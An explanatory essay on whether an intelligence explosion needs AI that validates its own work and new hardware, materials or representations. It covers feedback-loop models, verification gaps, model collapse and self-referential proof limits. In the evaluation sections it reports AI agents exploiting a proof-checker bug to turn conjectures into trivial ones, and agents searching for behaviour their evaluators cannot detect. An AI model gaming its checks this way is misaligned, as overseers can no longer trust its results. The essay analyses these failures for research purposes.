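# Does an intelligence explosion require AI that can validate its own work, and new hardware, materials or representations?

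## What does the claim say, and what does "requires" mean in it?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI improves AI, each improvement makes the next one easier, and progress becomes much faster than its earlier trend while still gathering pace. The process underneath, in which AI makes better AI which then makes better AI again, goes by the name of recursive self-improvement. The idea dates from the 1960s. It has become a practical question because AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

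According to the claim, an intelligence explosion cannot reach all fields until AI has two things. The first is validation, the ability to check its own improvements reliably without people. The second is a better substrate to run on or in, whether new chips, new materials or a new way of representing knowledge. Opponents reply that better software on existing chips, with imperfect checking, could be enough.

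### From designing a better machine to having one

Most later versions of the argument go back to a few lines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He left it implicit that this step repeats. The research group Forethought makes it explicit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where the first machine creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before.

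The validation claim is an objection to Good's use of the word "better". A designer who produces many candidates has to find out which of them are improvements. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) make this objection to Good directly in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They argue that generative models have made candidates extremely easy to produce, whether these are programs, proofs, molecular structures or designs for new models, so the shortage is now in judging them. If one family of models proposes the candidates, sets the target and judges the results, a rising score may show only that the models' outputs are increasingly consistent with one another.

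Good could reply that judging designs is also an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities is by definition better at judging designs. But the machine must then judge well before it counts as ultraintelligent, so Good's conclusion would not apply to one that designs brilliantly and judges poorly. The reply also covers only judgements that thought alone can settle. Good expected the design of the first machine to come from successive approximation by "speculation, theory, and experiment", and an experiment takes time and equipment however clever the experimenter is.

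The substrate claim challenges Good's argument at the step from a design to a working machine. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and probably to be "ultraparallel", with many components active at once and perhaps linked by miniature radio transmitters, though he allowed that a machine with reliable parts might manage without this. He thought simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He also remarked that a machine unwilling to design its own replacement could still improve itself bit by bit "by acquiring new equipment". In the passage on the explosion, however, he does not say where the equipment would come from or how long it would take to make.

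### What counts as an explosion, as validation and as substrate

Writers define the explosion in different ways, and the choice can settle part of the question in advance. Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, and people could still check the results. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, gave the 25 researchers they interviewed a stricter definition, in which the process eventually sustains itself without human intervention. Anyone who adopts that definition has already accepted most of the validation claim, because requiring a person to approve each change is a human intervention. The philosopher David Thorstad sets a still stricter condition in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), where machines' general intelligence must grow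 at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above ours. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow by three orders of magnitude, which is why most advocates have something faster than ordinary exponential growth in mind.

Defining an intelligence explosion only by its pace, as AI progress that is much faster than the earlier trend and still accelerating, leaves open what it requires. A *general* intelligence explosion is one that reaches nearly all cognitive work, not only fields such as coding and mathematics where a program can check the answers.

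Autonomous validation is an AI system's ability to establish, without human judgement, that a proposed change or result is a real improvement. The evaluator is whatever scores the change or result, such as a proof checker, a test suite, an experiment, a trained model or a person. An autonomous system can still interact with the outside world. Zenil and colleagues stress that it could read instruments, run experiments and submit its conjectures to independent verifiers with hardly any people involved.

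"Substrate" can mean hardware (the chips, their memory and the connections between them), the materials that hardware is made of, or the form in which a system represents knowledge, such as a neural network's numerical weights or explicit programs or equations. These can change separately. Engineers could make a radically new kind of chip from ordinary silicon, and a system that stored its knowledge as explicit programs could run on today's chips.

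### The three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three ways AI can improve AI. In the software loop, AI finds better training algorithms, better data and better ways of using computing power at run time, and the improved AI continues this work. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that existing factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories and do the work that supplies them, including mining and transporting raw materials.

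| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone makes progress accelerate | Room for growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months, to train a new model | About 50% | 12 to 13 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months, to refit factories and print new chips | About 65% | About 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Years, to build new factories | About 80% | About 5 orders of magnitude on energy captured on Earth |

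The last column is in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and the probabilities don't account for regulation, conflict or other human obstacles.

A software-only intelligence explosion runs on the software loop while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Forethought expects the software loop to start first, because its work is entirely virtual and its delays are the shortest, and the other loops to join later. Its estimate of the chance of acceleration rises to about 75% when the software and chip technology loops work together, and to about 90% with all three loops. So if the software loop is too weak to cause an explosion by itself, one could still happen, but later, because it would also depend on factories.

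For chips and materials, the substrate claim means that the software loop is not enough. The wait for materials might be especially long. Forethought places basic materials science inside the chip technology loop and notes that its results sometimes take a very long time to reach a chip, though it thinks chip design and ASML's work on manufacturing machines matter more to progress. New representations, however, count as software under Forethought's definition, which covers every improvement other than more computing power, and Chan and colleagues list "novel paradigms in AI" among software advances. Someone who thinks AI needs a new form of knowledge can therefore accept that the software loop could suffice, as long as the loop discovers that form along the way.

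Arguments about how strong these loops are often use the same few quantities. One is the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software means more AI researchers on the same chips. If r is above one, each doubling of research input more than doubles software efficiency, so the next doubling comes sooner. If r is below one, progress slows. The results of models of a software-only explosion depend largely on r.

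They also depend on how easily cognitive labour can replace computing power in research. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Researchers need experiment compute, which is the computing power used to test ideas rather than for final training runs or serving users. If labour is a poor replacement for experiment compute, a million AI researchers may spend much of their time waiting for the same chips.

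Finally, generation time is how long progress takes to go once round the loop. Forethought's 2026 essay compares it to microphone feedback. If a microphone is thirty metres from its loudspeaker, the howl grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to reach the microphone before it can be amplified again. In AI, each step may take months or years.

### Breakthroughs and steady improvement

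The substrate claim is interesting if "new hardware" means a breakthrough that the present line of development would not deliver by continuing as it is. If any better chip counts, the claim is close to trivial, because new chips come out every year.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a study of how AI might develop beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, similarly distinguish the evolution of a paradigm from a paradigm shift. Longer memory and the ability to keep learning after training count as evolution, since many researchers are already adding them to current models. A completely new architecture would be a shift, and so might a move to analog computing or to neuromorphic hardware, which imitates the signalling of nerve cells. They think shifts are likely to come when the existing approach reaches its limit, but are nearly impossible to forecast.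 Steady improvement, by comparison, has a strong record. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, and in their account, gains in algorithmic efficiency come largely from many small changes rather than a few inventions on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

Forethought estimates that chip technology can improve by about two more orders of magnitude within the current paradigm. The table's figure of six assumes that engineers come close to Landauer's limit, a physical minimum on the energy that ordinary irreversible computation must use. Someone who says that an explosion needs new hardware could mean the first two orders of magnitude or the four beyond them, and only those four clearly need a breakthrough.

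The validation requirement can be read in the same two ways. AI might take over checking bit by bit, as test suites, simulators and trained judges improve and people inspect a shrinking share of the results. Or AI might need an ability that no extension of current methods will produce.

### Four meanings of "requires"

A requirement can concern the *start* of an explosion, meaning that progress doesn't begin to accelerate until the missing thing arrives. Recursive self-improvement can begin without an explosion. Forethought uses the term very inclusively, covering cases in which people still do almost all the work and cases in which the gains soon fizzle out. Genewein and colleagues think weak loops of this kind are arguably running already, for example in automated searches for better network designs. Forecasters often look for a more precise milestone near the start, such as the AI Futures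 Project's "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

Growth that starts to accelerate may not keep accelerating. Thorstad's example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, so fast that one well-known model of the period projected it to reach infinity by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. He concludes that anyone arguing for an intelligence explosion has to show why rapid growth would continue through many orders of magnitude, which is much harder than showing that it is under way. One reason it might not is generation time, the time each round of improvement takes. Forethought's 2026 essay argues that faster-than-exponential growth would probably end once generation time can't be shortened any further,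 and training runs and chip factories both limit how short it can get, at least for a time.

The claim may also be about what an explosion needs to become *general*. In mathematics and coding, models can make their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. AI research is largely similar, since an AI agent can try a change and measure the result. Chan and colleagues observe that advances in biology may have to rely on real-world feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive. They think AI could become superhuman in a few domains long before it does in all of them. Someone could accept an explosion in software and mathematics and still hold that it wouldn't extend to medicine or materials science until AI had better ways to validate its work.

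Last, a requirement may determine *how far* an explosion goes before reaching a limit. If Forethought's figures are roughly right and capabilities keep tracking effective compute as they have recently, software improvements alone could produce about four more jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two successive OpenAI language models. Improvements in chip technology would add about two. In this sense, new hardware would raise the limit, whether or not it is needed earlier in the process.

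Whether an intelligence explosion requires new hardware can depend on whether "requires" means needed to start or needed to continue. In Forethought's "bumpy" scenario, AI automates software research and progress shoots up, then slows after about three orders of magnitude, roughly one GPT-sized jump. Later the chip loops take over, slowly at first, and progress eventually becomes extremely fast. This explosion starts on existing chips but needs new hardware to continue past the stall. It is unclear from the scenario whether it needs a hardware *breakthrough*, since ordinary improvements and more chips might be enough. In the "gradual" scenario, by contrast, software and chip technology together are too weak to make progress accelerate, and the explosion depends from the beginning on building factories.

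### Who holds which half

Zenil and colleagues, who work from algorithmic information theory, argue that an intelligence explosion requires both self-validation and new representations. Their condition is "symbolic model synthesis", which means building explicit structures, such as programs, equations or causal models, and testing them against evidence or formal rules. They define it by function, so a neural network that did this would qualify. Those who argue that new chips or materials are needed tend to study or design computing hardware and to base their argument on the limits of present chips.

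Other sceptics and agnostics treat neither half of the claim as a requirement. Genewein and colleagues list several potential bottlenecks, including the lack of scalable evaluation, the limits of current hardware and the possibility that neural networks are insufficient. They say it is hard to tell which would halt progress and which would only slow it. Thorstad's doubts are mainly about growth rates, for example because good ideas tend to become harder to find. By contrast, Chan and colleagues and Forethought think a software-only explosion is a serious possibility, though not a certainty.

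Anyone who asserts both halves makes a stronger claim than any of these people. The joint claim fails if either requirement is dispensable, and evidence for one does not by itself establish the other. Suppose someone gives each half a probability of 60%. If the two are independent, the joint claim has a probability of 36%, and even if they are connected, it cannot exceed 60%. They may well be connected, because people have to make and measure a new material to know whether it works. An AI system that cannot validate results in the laboratory would therefore also be slow to find better materials for its chips. That would be a reason to expect the new substrate to arrive late, but it would not make the substrate more necessary.

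## Why would runaway improvement need AI that can check its own work?

In each cycle of recursive self-improvement, a person or an AI system proposes a change, such as a new training method, a different mix of data or faster code, and an evaluator scores it. The change is kept if the score is good enough and discarded otherwise. The next proposal builds on the changes kept so far.

Proposals already take little effort to generate, so the case for autonomous validation depends on the need to score them. Part of that case is about speed. Suppose people check every proposal, and checking takes half the time of each round. Even if AI did everything else instantly, rounds would be only twice as fast. If checking took a tenth of the time, they could be at most ten times as fast. Software developers already face this limit. AI tools write code faster than people can review it, as Song, Cai and Zhao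 point out in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), and developers increasingly leave the reviewing to AI as well.

An AI evaluator removes the delay, but if it accepts too many bad changes, the system gets worse and every later round builds on the damage.

### What a mistaken evaluator costs

Take an invented example. One proposal in ten is good and improves a system's performance by 2%, while each of the other nine makes it 1% worse. The evaluator accepts 80% of the good proposals and a share *f* of the bad ones. The average effect of a proposal is then

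0.1 × 0.8 × 2% − 0.9 × *f* × 1% = (0.16 − 0.9*f*)%.

If the evaluator accepts 5% of bad proposals, each proposal raises the system's performance by 0.115% on average, and a thousand of them roughly triple it. If the evaluator accepts 20% of bad proposals, each proposal lowers performance by 0.02% on average, and a thousand of them cut it by nearly a fifth. The break-even point is just under 18%.

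The evaluator in the losing loop correctly judges 80% of the good proposals and 80% of the bad ones. But bad proposals are nine times as common, so out of every hundred proposals it accepts eight good ones and eighteen bad ones.

The same evaluator can also go from useful to harmful without changing. If easy gains run out and only one proposal in fifty is good, the break-even rate for accepting bad proposals drops to about 3.3%. An evaluator that accepts 5% of bad proposals, and that tripled performance before, now makes the system slowly worse. One reason to expect good proposals to become rarer is an estimate, cited by Genewein and colleagues, that keeping up Moore's law, the long-running improvement in chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They add that AI might easily make up for this, since a developer could run 18 times as many artificial researchers within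 hours or weeks. But more researchers also make more proposals, and if the evaluator accepts bad ones at a rate above break-even, the system gets worse faster.

One remedy is to have a second evaluator approve each proposal as well. If it is as accurate as the one in the losing loop and their mistakes are independent, 64% of good proposals pass both checks but only 4% of bad ones do, and the loop gains 0.092% per proposal. When only one proposal in fifty is good, the loop needs three such checks to gain. These gains depend on the mistakes being independent, because repeating a check doesn't help with a kind of change the evaluator always misjudges.

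The example also assumes that the evaluator stays the same. When a model evaluates its own successors, some of the accepted changes alter the evaluator, and one bad change to it can raise *f* in every later round.

### Is checking easier than producing?

The best reason to think AI could check its own work is that recognising a good answer is often easier than finding one. You can check a finished sudoku in a minute or two, even if it took half an hour to solve. A model that can recognise its own better answers could write many, keep the ones it approves and train on those, without help from people or a stronger model.

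Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how far this can go. Their central quantity is the generation–verification gap. For a generator G and a verifier V,

gap(G, V) = (average score of G's answers after V has filtered them) − (average score of all G's answers).

When the same model generates and checks the answers, the gap is how much it can gain from its own judgement. If the gap is zero, the answers it keeps are no better than its answers in general, and training on them doesn't improve it at the task. The team also calculated a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement, because a model that is right 99% of the time can gain only one more percentage point.

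Song and colleagues had models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families write 128 answers to each of several thousand mathematics problems and then grade every answer. For the smallest models, the gap was zero or negative under nearly every grading method, even though these models solved some of the problems. Among larger models, the relative gap rose steadily with the computing power used in pre-training, at least when the model had to reason before giving a score. The researchers then paired different models as generator and verifier. A stronger verifier widened the gap, but a stronger generator narrowed it, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. In a self-improving system both get stronger together, so only experiments can show whether the gap widens or narrows overall. The relative gap grew on these mathematics problems, which is mildly encouraging for self-improvement.

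On trivia questions, by contrast, the gap stayed below one percentage point at every model size, presumably because a model either has learned a fact or hasn't, and rechecking its answer adds little. On small sudoku puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve, only the largest models gained anything. One with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) solved 9% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers added 17 points. So even when a task is easy to check, the model has to be capable of doing the checking.

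When the team repeated the whole procedure, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds in both small and large models. The smallest model in this test became more likely to solve a problem in one or a few attempts, but with many attempts it solved fewer problems than before, probably because it couldn't recognise its rare correct answers and filtered them out. Combining grading methods helped, as the independent second check does in the example above. For one small model, the best single method gave a gap of 5.3 points, and requiring approval from two methods that made different mistakes raised it to 7.7.

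These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than today's, so the results don't establish current limits. The explanation for the levelling-off, that no new information enters the loop, depends less on the models' age. One exception is that a model can use extra computing power to search for a better answer than it would give offhand, and then train on what it finds. Genewein and colleagues compare this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which improved by training on the results of its own searches. But AlphaZero could always use the rules of the game to determine who had won.

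### Training on one's own output

A model that trains on its own unfiltered output can deteriorate. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made this effect, called model collapse, widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Suppose each generation of a model learns from a sample of a million items that its predecessor produced. Anything that turns up less than once in a million items will probably be missing from the sample. The next model then never learns it, and nothing later in the loop can bring it back. Rare things disappear early, and eventually the output narrows until it hardly resembles the original data. Shumailov and colleagues proved that if each generation re-estimates a bell curve from its predecessor's output, the spread shrinks to zero. Limits on what a network can represent and on how well training works add further errors, and all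 these errors can compound.

Researchers repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on text generated by its previous version. Performance fell, but it fell only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original human text in every round.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) examined the objection that real developers keep their old data. They trained sequences of small language models on children's stories. Errors grew with each generation when a model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to the original stories and all earlier output. Models of molecules behaved similarly, though image models still got slowly worse even when data accumulated. In a simple mathematical version, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, while accumulating it keeps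 the error below a fixed bound. Keeping the original data matters as well as having more data, because error still grows slowly without limit if each generation trains on an ever larger set that is entirely synthetic.

Later results make the reply less reassuring. Dohmatob and colleagues found that deterioration can persist even when real data makes up a constant share of each round, as summarised in *SIGMA* (2026). Accumulated synthetic data can also leave the final model worse than one trained on the real data alone, according to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025). Some theoretical results guarantee stability, but *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) notes that they assume an accurate first model and a high share of clean data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that, for language models, mixing real and synthetic data is safe only while the synthetic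 share stays below a limit that depends on the task.

Some of this disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider it avoided if the error stays bounded, while other researchers say any model that ends up worse than its starting point has collapsed. Bounded error isn't enough for an intelligence explosion, because each generation has to be better than the last.

A model could improve by training on its own output if a verifier filters out the bad examples. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) began with an image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits. They retrained it 40 times on its own output, using an outside verifier to remove the poor images. By the end, its digits looked about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real examples. Their mathematical analysis shows that, in the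 long run, the model converges on the verifier's own estimate of the truth. Making the verifier stricter changes only how fast this happens. If the verifier is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse.

Song, Cai and Zhao tested what happens when models that write code review their own training data. In each round, the model wrote a pool of programs, a review policy picked 5,000 of them, and the team fine-tuned the model on those. The policies were no review, fixed outside checks such as whether a program compiles, and review by the model itself. Under all three, the models ended up performing worse than they had at the start. In the clearest failure of self-review, the model's approval of its own programs rose while their correctness fell. A filter changes the training data only if it favours some outputs over others, so once a model approves everything it writes equally, its review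 has the same effect as no review.

Song, Cai and Zhao conclude that stable self-training of this kind needs external verification, but the external checks in their experiments didn't prevent the decline either. A program can compile and still give wrong answers. Their results support a slightly different conclusion, that an evaluator has to be independent of the model and also test the quality that the loop is supposed to improve. The main experiments used a model with 1.1 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a larger model would presumably start out as a better reviewer.

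### From proof checkers to self-assessment

The evaluators that developers use vary a good deal in independence and accuracy. Chen, Wang and Qu rank them from most to least reliable in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers.

| Evaluator | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifiers | Proof checkers, type systems | They cover only what someone can state formally |
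| Execution feedback | Test suites, compilers, benchmarks | Wrong solutions can pass, and systems eventually exploit any fixed benchmark |
| Learned judges | Reward models, language models acting as judges | The judge's own competence limits them, and systems can learn to please the judge |
| Intrinsic signals | A model's confidence, or the agreement among its answers | They are the easiest to exploit |

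Methods nearer the top of the table are more reliable but work for fewer tasks. A proof checker brings *f* close to zero, which is why Gödel machines would rely on proof alone. These are hypothetical programs that rewrite themselves only after proving that the rewrite helps. Few changes to an AI system come with a proof, so for most of them the choice is between running a test and asking a judge.

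Chen and colleagues find that the systems with the most impressive self-improvement use evaluators near the top. They describe this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Fields with good evaluators, such as coding and mathematics, may also be easier for AI in other ways, which could explain the pattern. The Mirror Loop study, which they describe, comes closer to isolating the evaluator's effect. Models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback, and the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. The models were rewording more than improving. Adding a single verification step in the third round made the amount of new information rise again.

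Lower down the ranking, mistakes also stop being independent. A system that rewards answers for the model's confidence in them over-rewards confident mistakes, and so reinforces the errors that the model is least likely to detect. A separate learned judge is better but still limited. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that language models' judgements match people's about 80% of the time. A judge that was right about 80% of proposed improvements would match the evaluator in the losing loop, though agreement with people is not the same measure. They also cite work finding that when a system optimises hard against a learned score, its true quality rises for a while and then falls, even as the score keeps going up.

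The ranking assumes that someone has already decided what to improve. A loop could have an honest and accurate evaluator and still work only on a question that no longer matters. For example, a proof checker can confirm a theorem without showing that it was worth proving. Chen and colleagues treat choosing the question as a separate problem that comes before verification, and they think current measurements barely cover it.

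Nearly all the work in the survey keeps people involved. Usually the scoring is automatic, and a person audits the results and decides what to deploy. This weakens the argument about speed, because people who inspect one result in a hundred cause much less delay than people who check every change. But it helps only if the automatic scoring is good enough for the other ninety-nine.

### The Evaluation Problem

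In practice, the share of bad changes that get through tends to rise, rather than staying fixed as it does in the worked example. A system that tries thousands of candidates and keeps the highest-scoring ones is also, in effect, searching for flaws in the scoring, and it will find more of them as it tries more candidates.

This is central to what Genewein and colleagues call the Evaluation Problem. They want feedback that developers can scale up rapidly, that gives frequent numerical scores, that measures *general* intelligence and that still works once AI outperforms people. Nobody knows how to build it. They think self-improvement may stall or degenerate without it, and they count this problem among the most plausible practical barriers. Systems may max out the benchmarks, so that progress levels off. Worse, they may adapt to bugs and chance correlations in the tests, and then behave in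 ways nobody wanted.

In 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face and the evaluation organisation METR described incidents in which groups of AI agents had a goal, an automated evaluator and a great deal of computing power. When ordinary methods failed, the agents began to coordinate and look for other approaches. Designers build evaluators for the behaviour they anticipate, so a large enough search can reach behaviour that the evaluator mostly cannot detect.

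AI agents can exploit even an automated proof checker. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which a group of agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent discovered a bug in the checker that let it rewrite a problem into a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. A checker guarantees only that a proof is valid for the statement it receives, and only if the software works as intended. Here the software had a bug, and the statement had been changed. Some of the agents pointed out the cheating to the rest, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Genewein and colleagues think this could have contained the problem if the agents had been able to impose sanctions. Such policing would also be a form of AI validation, though it would need protection against agents that collude or persuade each other to drop their objections.

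Evaluation gets even harder when AI surpasses people, because there are no better human solutions to compare with, and people can't examine results quickly enough. Genewein and colleagues suggest automating the production of tests, such as by having one system set problems for another to solve. It is unclear how any finite set of such tests would measure general intelligence. They also suggest scoring systems on an open-ended goal that would require general intelligence, such as scientific progress. Feedback on that goal is sparse, so evaluations would be slow and their results noisy. A system that relied on them might well improve, but each round of improvement would be slow.

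### Can an imperfect evaluator be enough?

The evaluator doesn't have to be especially good. Natural selection has produced eyes and brains, even though most mutations do nothing useful and many animals survive or die by luck. Referees disagree about which papers deserve publication, and many published findings turn out to be wrong, but science still advances. Language is another example, since children learn it from people who learned it the same way. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* models that process mathematically and predicts that successive generations can settle on a stable, structured set of data instead of degenerating, although its networks are much simpler than real ones.

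An experiment in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) also directly supports this. A network learned arithmetic from answers that another network had generated and a verifier had picked. Verifiers were scored from 0.5, for picking answers at random, to 1, for a perfect verifier. With random picking, even ten million generated examples, fifty times the generator's own training set, produced a worse model than the generator. A perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy, but a score of only about 0.6 was enough for the new model to overtake the generator.

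The worked example also shows that getting the evaluator past break-even matters far more than making it close to perfect. An evaluator that accepts 15% of bad proposals still gains 0.025% per proposal. That is less than a quarter of the gain at 5%, but if AI makes proposals easy to produce, running nearly five times as many makes up the difference. Later correction can also turn a loss into a gain. When the evaluator accepts 20% of bad proposals (*f* = 20%), the loop loses on average, but if further tests find and reverse half of the bad changes, it gains 0.07% per proposal.

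However, evolution and science rely on outside tests, which a model grading itself lacks. An animal's survival doesn't depend on its own opinion of its fitness, and an experiment can produce a result the scientist didn't expect. Mistakes in such tests are largely random, so they tend to average out over many trials, but the analysis by Yi and colleagues shows that bias doesn't. The comparison therefore supports loops with a noisy outside evaluator much better than loops that rely on self-assessment. Evolution also took billions of years, while an intelligence explosion is by definition fast.

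A second reply is that evaluators will improve along with everything else. Chen and colleagues count at least five separate lines of work in 2026 that pursue this, including systems that develop tests alongside the code they test and systems that mainly train the verifier. They also describe A-Evolve-Training, an autonomous system that ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks without human intervention. It came eighth out of about 4,000 on a public leaderboard. Partway through, the system detected that its internal measure of progress was reaching record highs while its external results weren't changing. From then on, it treated a high internal score of that kind as evidence against a candidate.

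That is the skill that sceptics say is missing, and a system used it without help. But people had chosen the objective, and the system could tell that its internal measure had gone wrong only by comparing it with external results. Chen and colleagues think the pivotal empirical question of the next two years is whether evaluators that evolve with the systems they judge can escape shared errors or merely add another layer of them.

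For validation to keep up, the evaluator has to improve about as fast as good proposals become scarce. In the example, it can accept at most about 18% of bad proposals when one proposal in ten is good, 3.3% when one in fifty is good and 1.6% when one in a hundred is. Better AI could help by judging proposals more accurately and by writing better ones. But it can't remove the need for some contact with the world outside the loop, and nobody has established how little contact is enough.

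## Do theorems about self-reference rule out reliable self-checking?

A system that could prove that each change to itself was an improvement would never accept a bad change, so noisy evaluators would no longer be a problem. But several theorems limit what a formal system can prove about itself and what a program can determine about other programs, and these limits can seem to rule out autonomous validation permanently.

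### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked out in detail how a program could improve itself by proof alone. His program starts with two parts, one that works on its task and one that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms, statements that it takes as given. These describe its hardware, its own initial code, its environment and its utility function, which is typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the program together with a proof that

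expected utility of making the rewrite now > expected utility of keeping the present code and searching further.

The machine only then makes the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side accounts for every better rewrite the machine might find by waiting, so a proof shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber therefore calls such rewrites globally optimal. His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also need to be true. A consistent description of the environment can still be wrong, and a proof based on it could lead the machine to make a harmful change.

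Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program could list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Some of those statements may be about which rewrites would help. A Gödel machine would have to pass over such improvements even with unlimited time, and Schmidhuber notes that one can construct environments in which it never proves that any rewrite helps. This doesn't trouble him, because he thinks people couldn't do much with an unprovable improvement either. But people often adopt changes because they did well in tests, without proof that they help.

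A Gödel machine could in principle do something similar, because it can run a program, record the output as a theorem and use that theorem in later proofs. With suitable axioms about probability, it might prove that a change with good test results raises *expected* utility. The proof would then depend mostly on the axioms that connect past results with future performance, which someone has to supply.

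Nobody has built a useful Gödel machine, mainly because the search for proofs takes far too long, not because of incompleteness. Schmidhuber's initial searcher runs many small proof-writing programs and gives each a share of the time that shrinks rapidly with the program's length. Suppose the programming language has ten instructions and the shortest program that finds a useful proof is thirty instructions long. That program gets 10⁻³⁰ of the time, so on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, it would advance one step about every 32,000 years. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but the slow searcher would first have to find a proof that the replacement helps. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, concludes that the approach is not computationally feasible in practice. Modern AI adds another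 difficulty, since nobody can write down axioms that could be used to prove that a new mix of training data will produce a better model.

### The Löbian obstacle

Even with a fast proof searcher, a machine that relies on proof would have trouble trusting a successor that reasons as it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They wanted agents that would approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which would approve further ones, like a repeating pattern of tiles. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to the most straightforward way of building such agents.

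Löb's theorem implies that no consistent formal system of the kind it covers can prove that everything it proves is true. By the theorem, such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only if it can also prove S. So a system that could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" could also prove that 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent.

The proof is short. Write □S for "the system can prove S", and suppose that the system can prove □S → S.

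1. Gödel's methods make it possible to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S", or □L → S.
2. If the system can prove L, it can prove □L → S. It can also prove □L, by checking its own proof of L. Together these give S. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □S.
3. Combining that with □S → S gives □L → S.
4. But □L → S is equivalent to L, so the system has now proved L, and it can therefore prove □L.
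5. From □L and □L → S, it follows that S.

Suppose an agent, A, acts only after proving in a formal system T that the action is safe. It considers building a faster agent, B, which would use the same rule and the same system. A cannot list everything B will do, because B is meant to handle situations that A hasn't worked through. But A can establish that B will take an action only if T proves the action safe. To approve B, A has to get from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe" for every action B might take. Löb's theorem allows that step only where T can prove the action safe outright. A could therefore approve B's actions only one at a time, by finding each proof itself, which is the work B was meant to do.

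A could instead build a successor that uses a weaker formal system, if T can prove the weaker system reliable. That successor could approve only a replacement with a still weaker system, so each replacement would be able to prove less than the one before. An agent that started with ten such levels would run out after ten replacements. This makes the approach a poor basis for an intelligence explosion.

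The obstacle also affects Gödel machines. To prove that a new proof searcher is beneficial, the machine must generally show that the rewrites this searcher later approves will be good. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem doesn't provide that assurance, because it assumes that the axioms are consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

### Ways round the obstacle

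Some researchers change the logic. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver has every agent reason in the same formal system but gives each a slightly different criterion for action. The criteria appear to get stricter from one agent to the next, so each agent can accept its successor's. But they depend on numbers with no definite values, so in effect they are all equivalent, and the chain of successors can continue indefinitely. Weaver concedes that the system is nonstandard, and he doubts that the problem as usually posed has a standard solution.

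*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) extends the problem from proof to knowledge and belief. The derivation of Löb's theorem uses three rules about provability, and the usual logics of knowledge and belief have similar rules. These logics become inconsistent once an agent can form the kind of self-referential sentence used in step 1. The paper presents two alternative logics that avoid this inconsistency and still model knowledge and belief in a recognisably human way.

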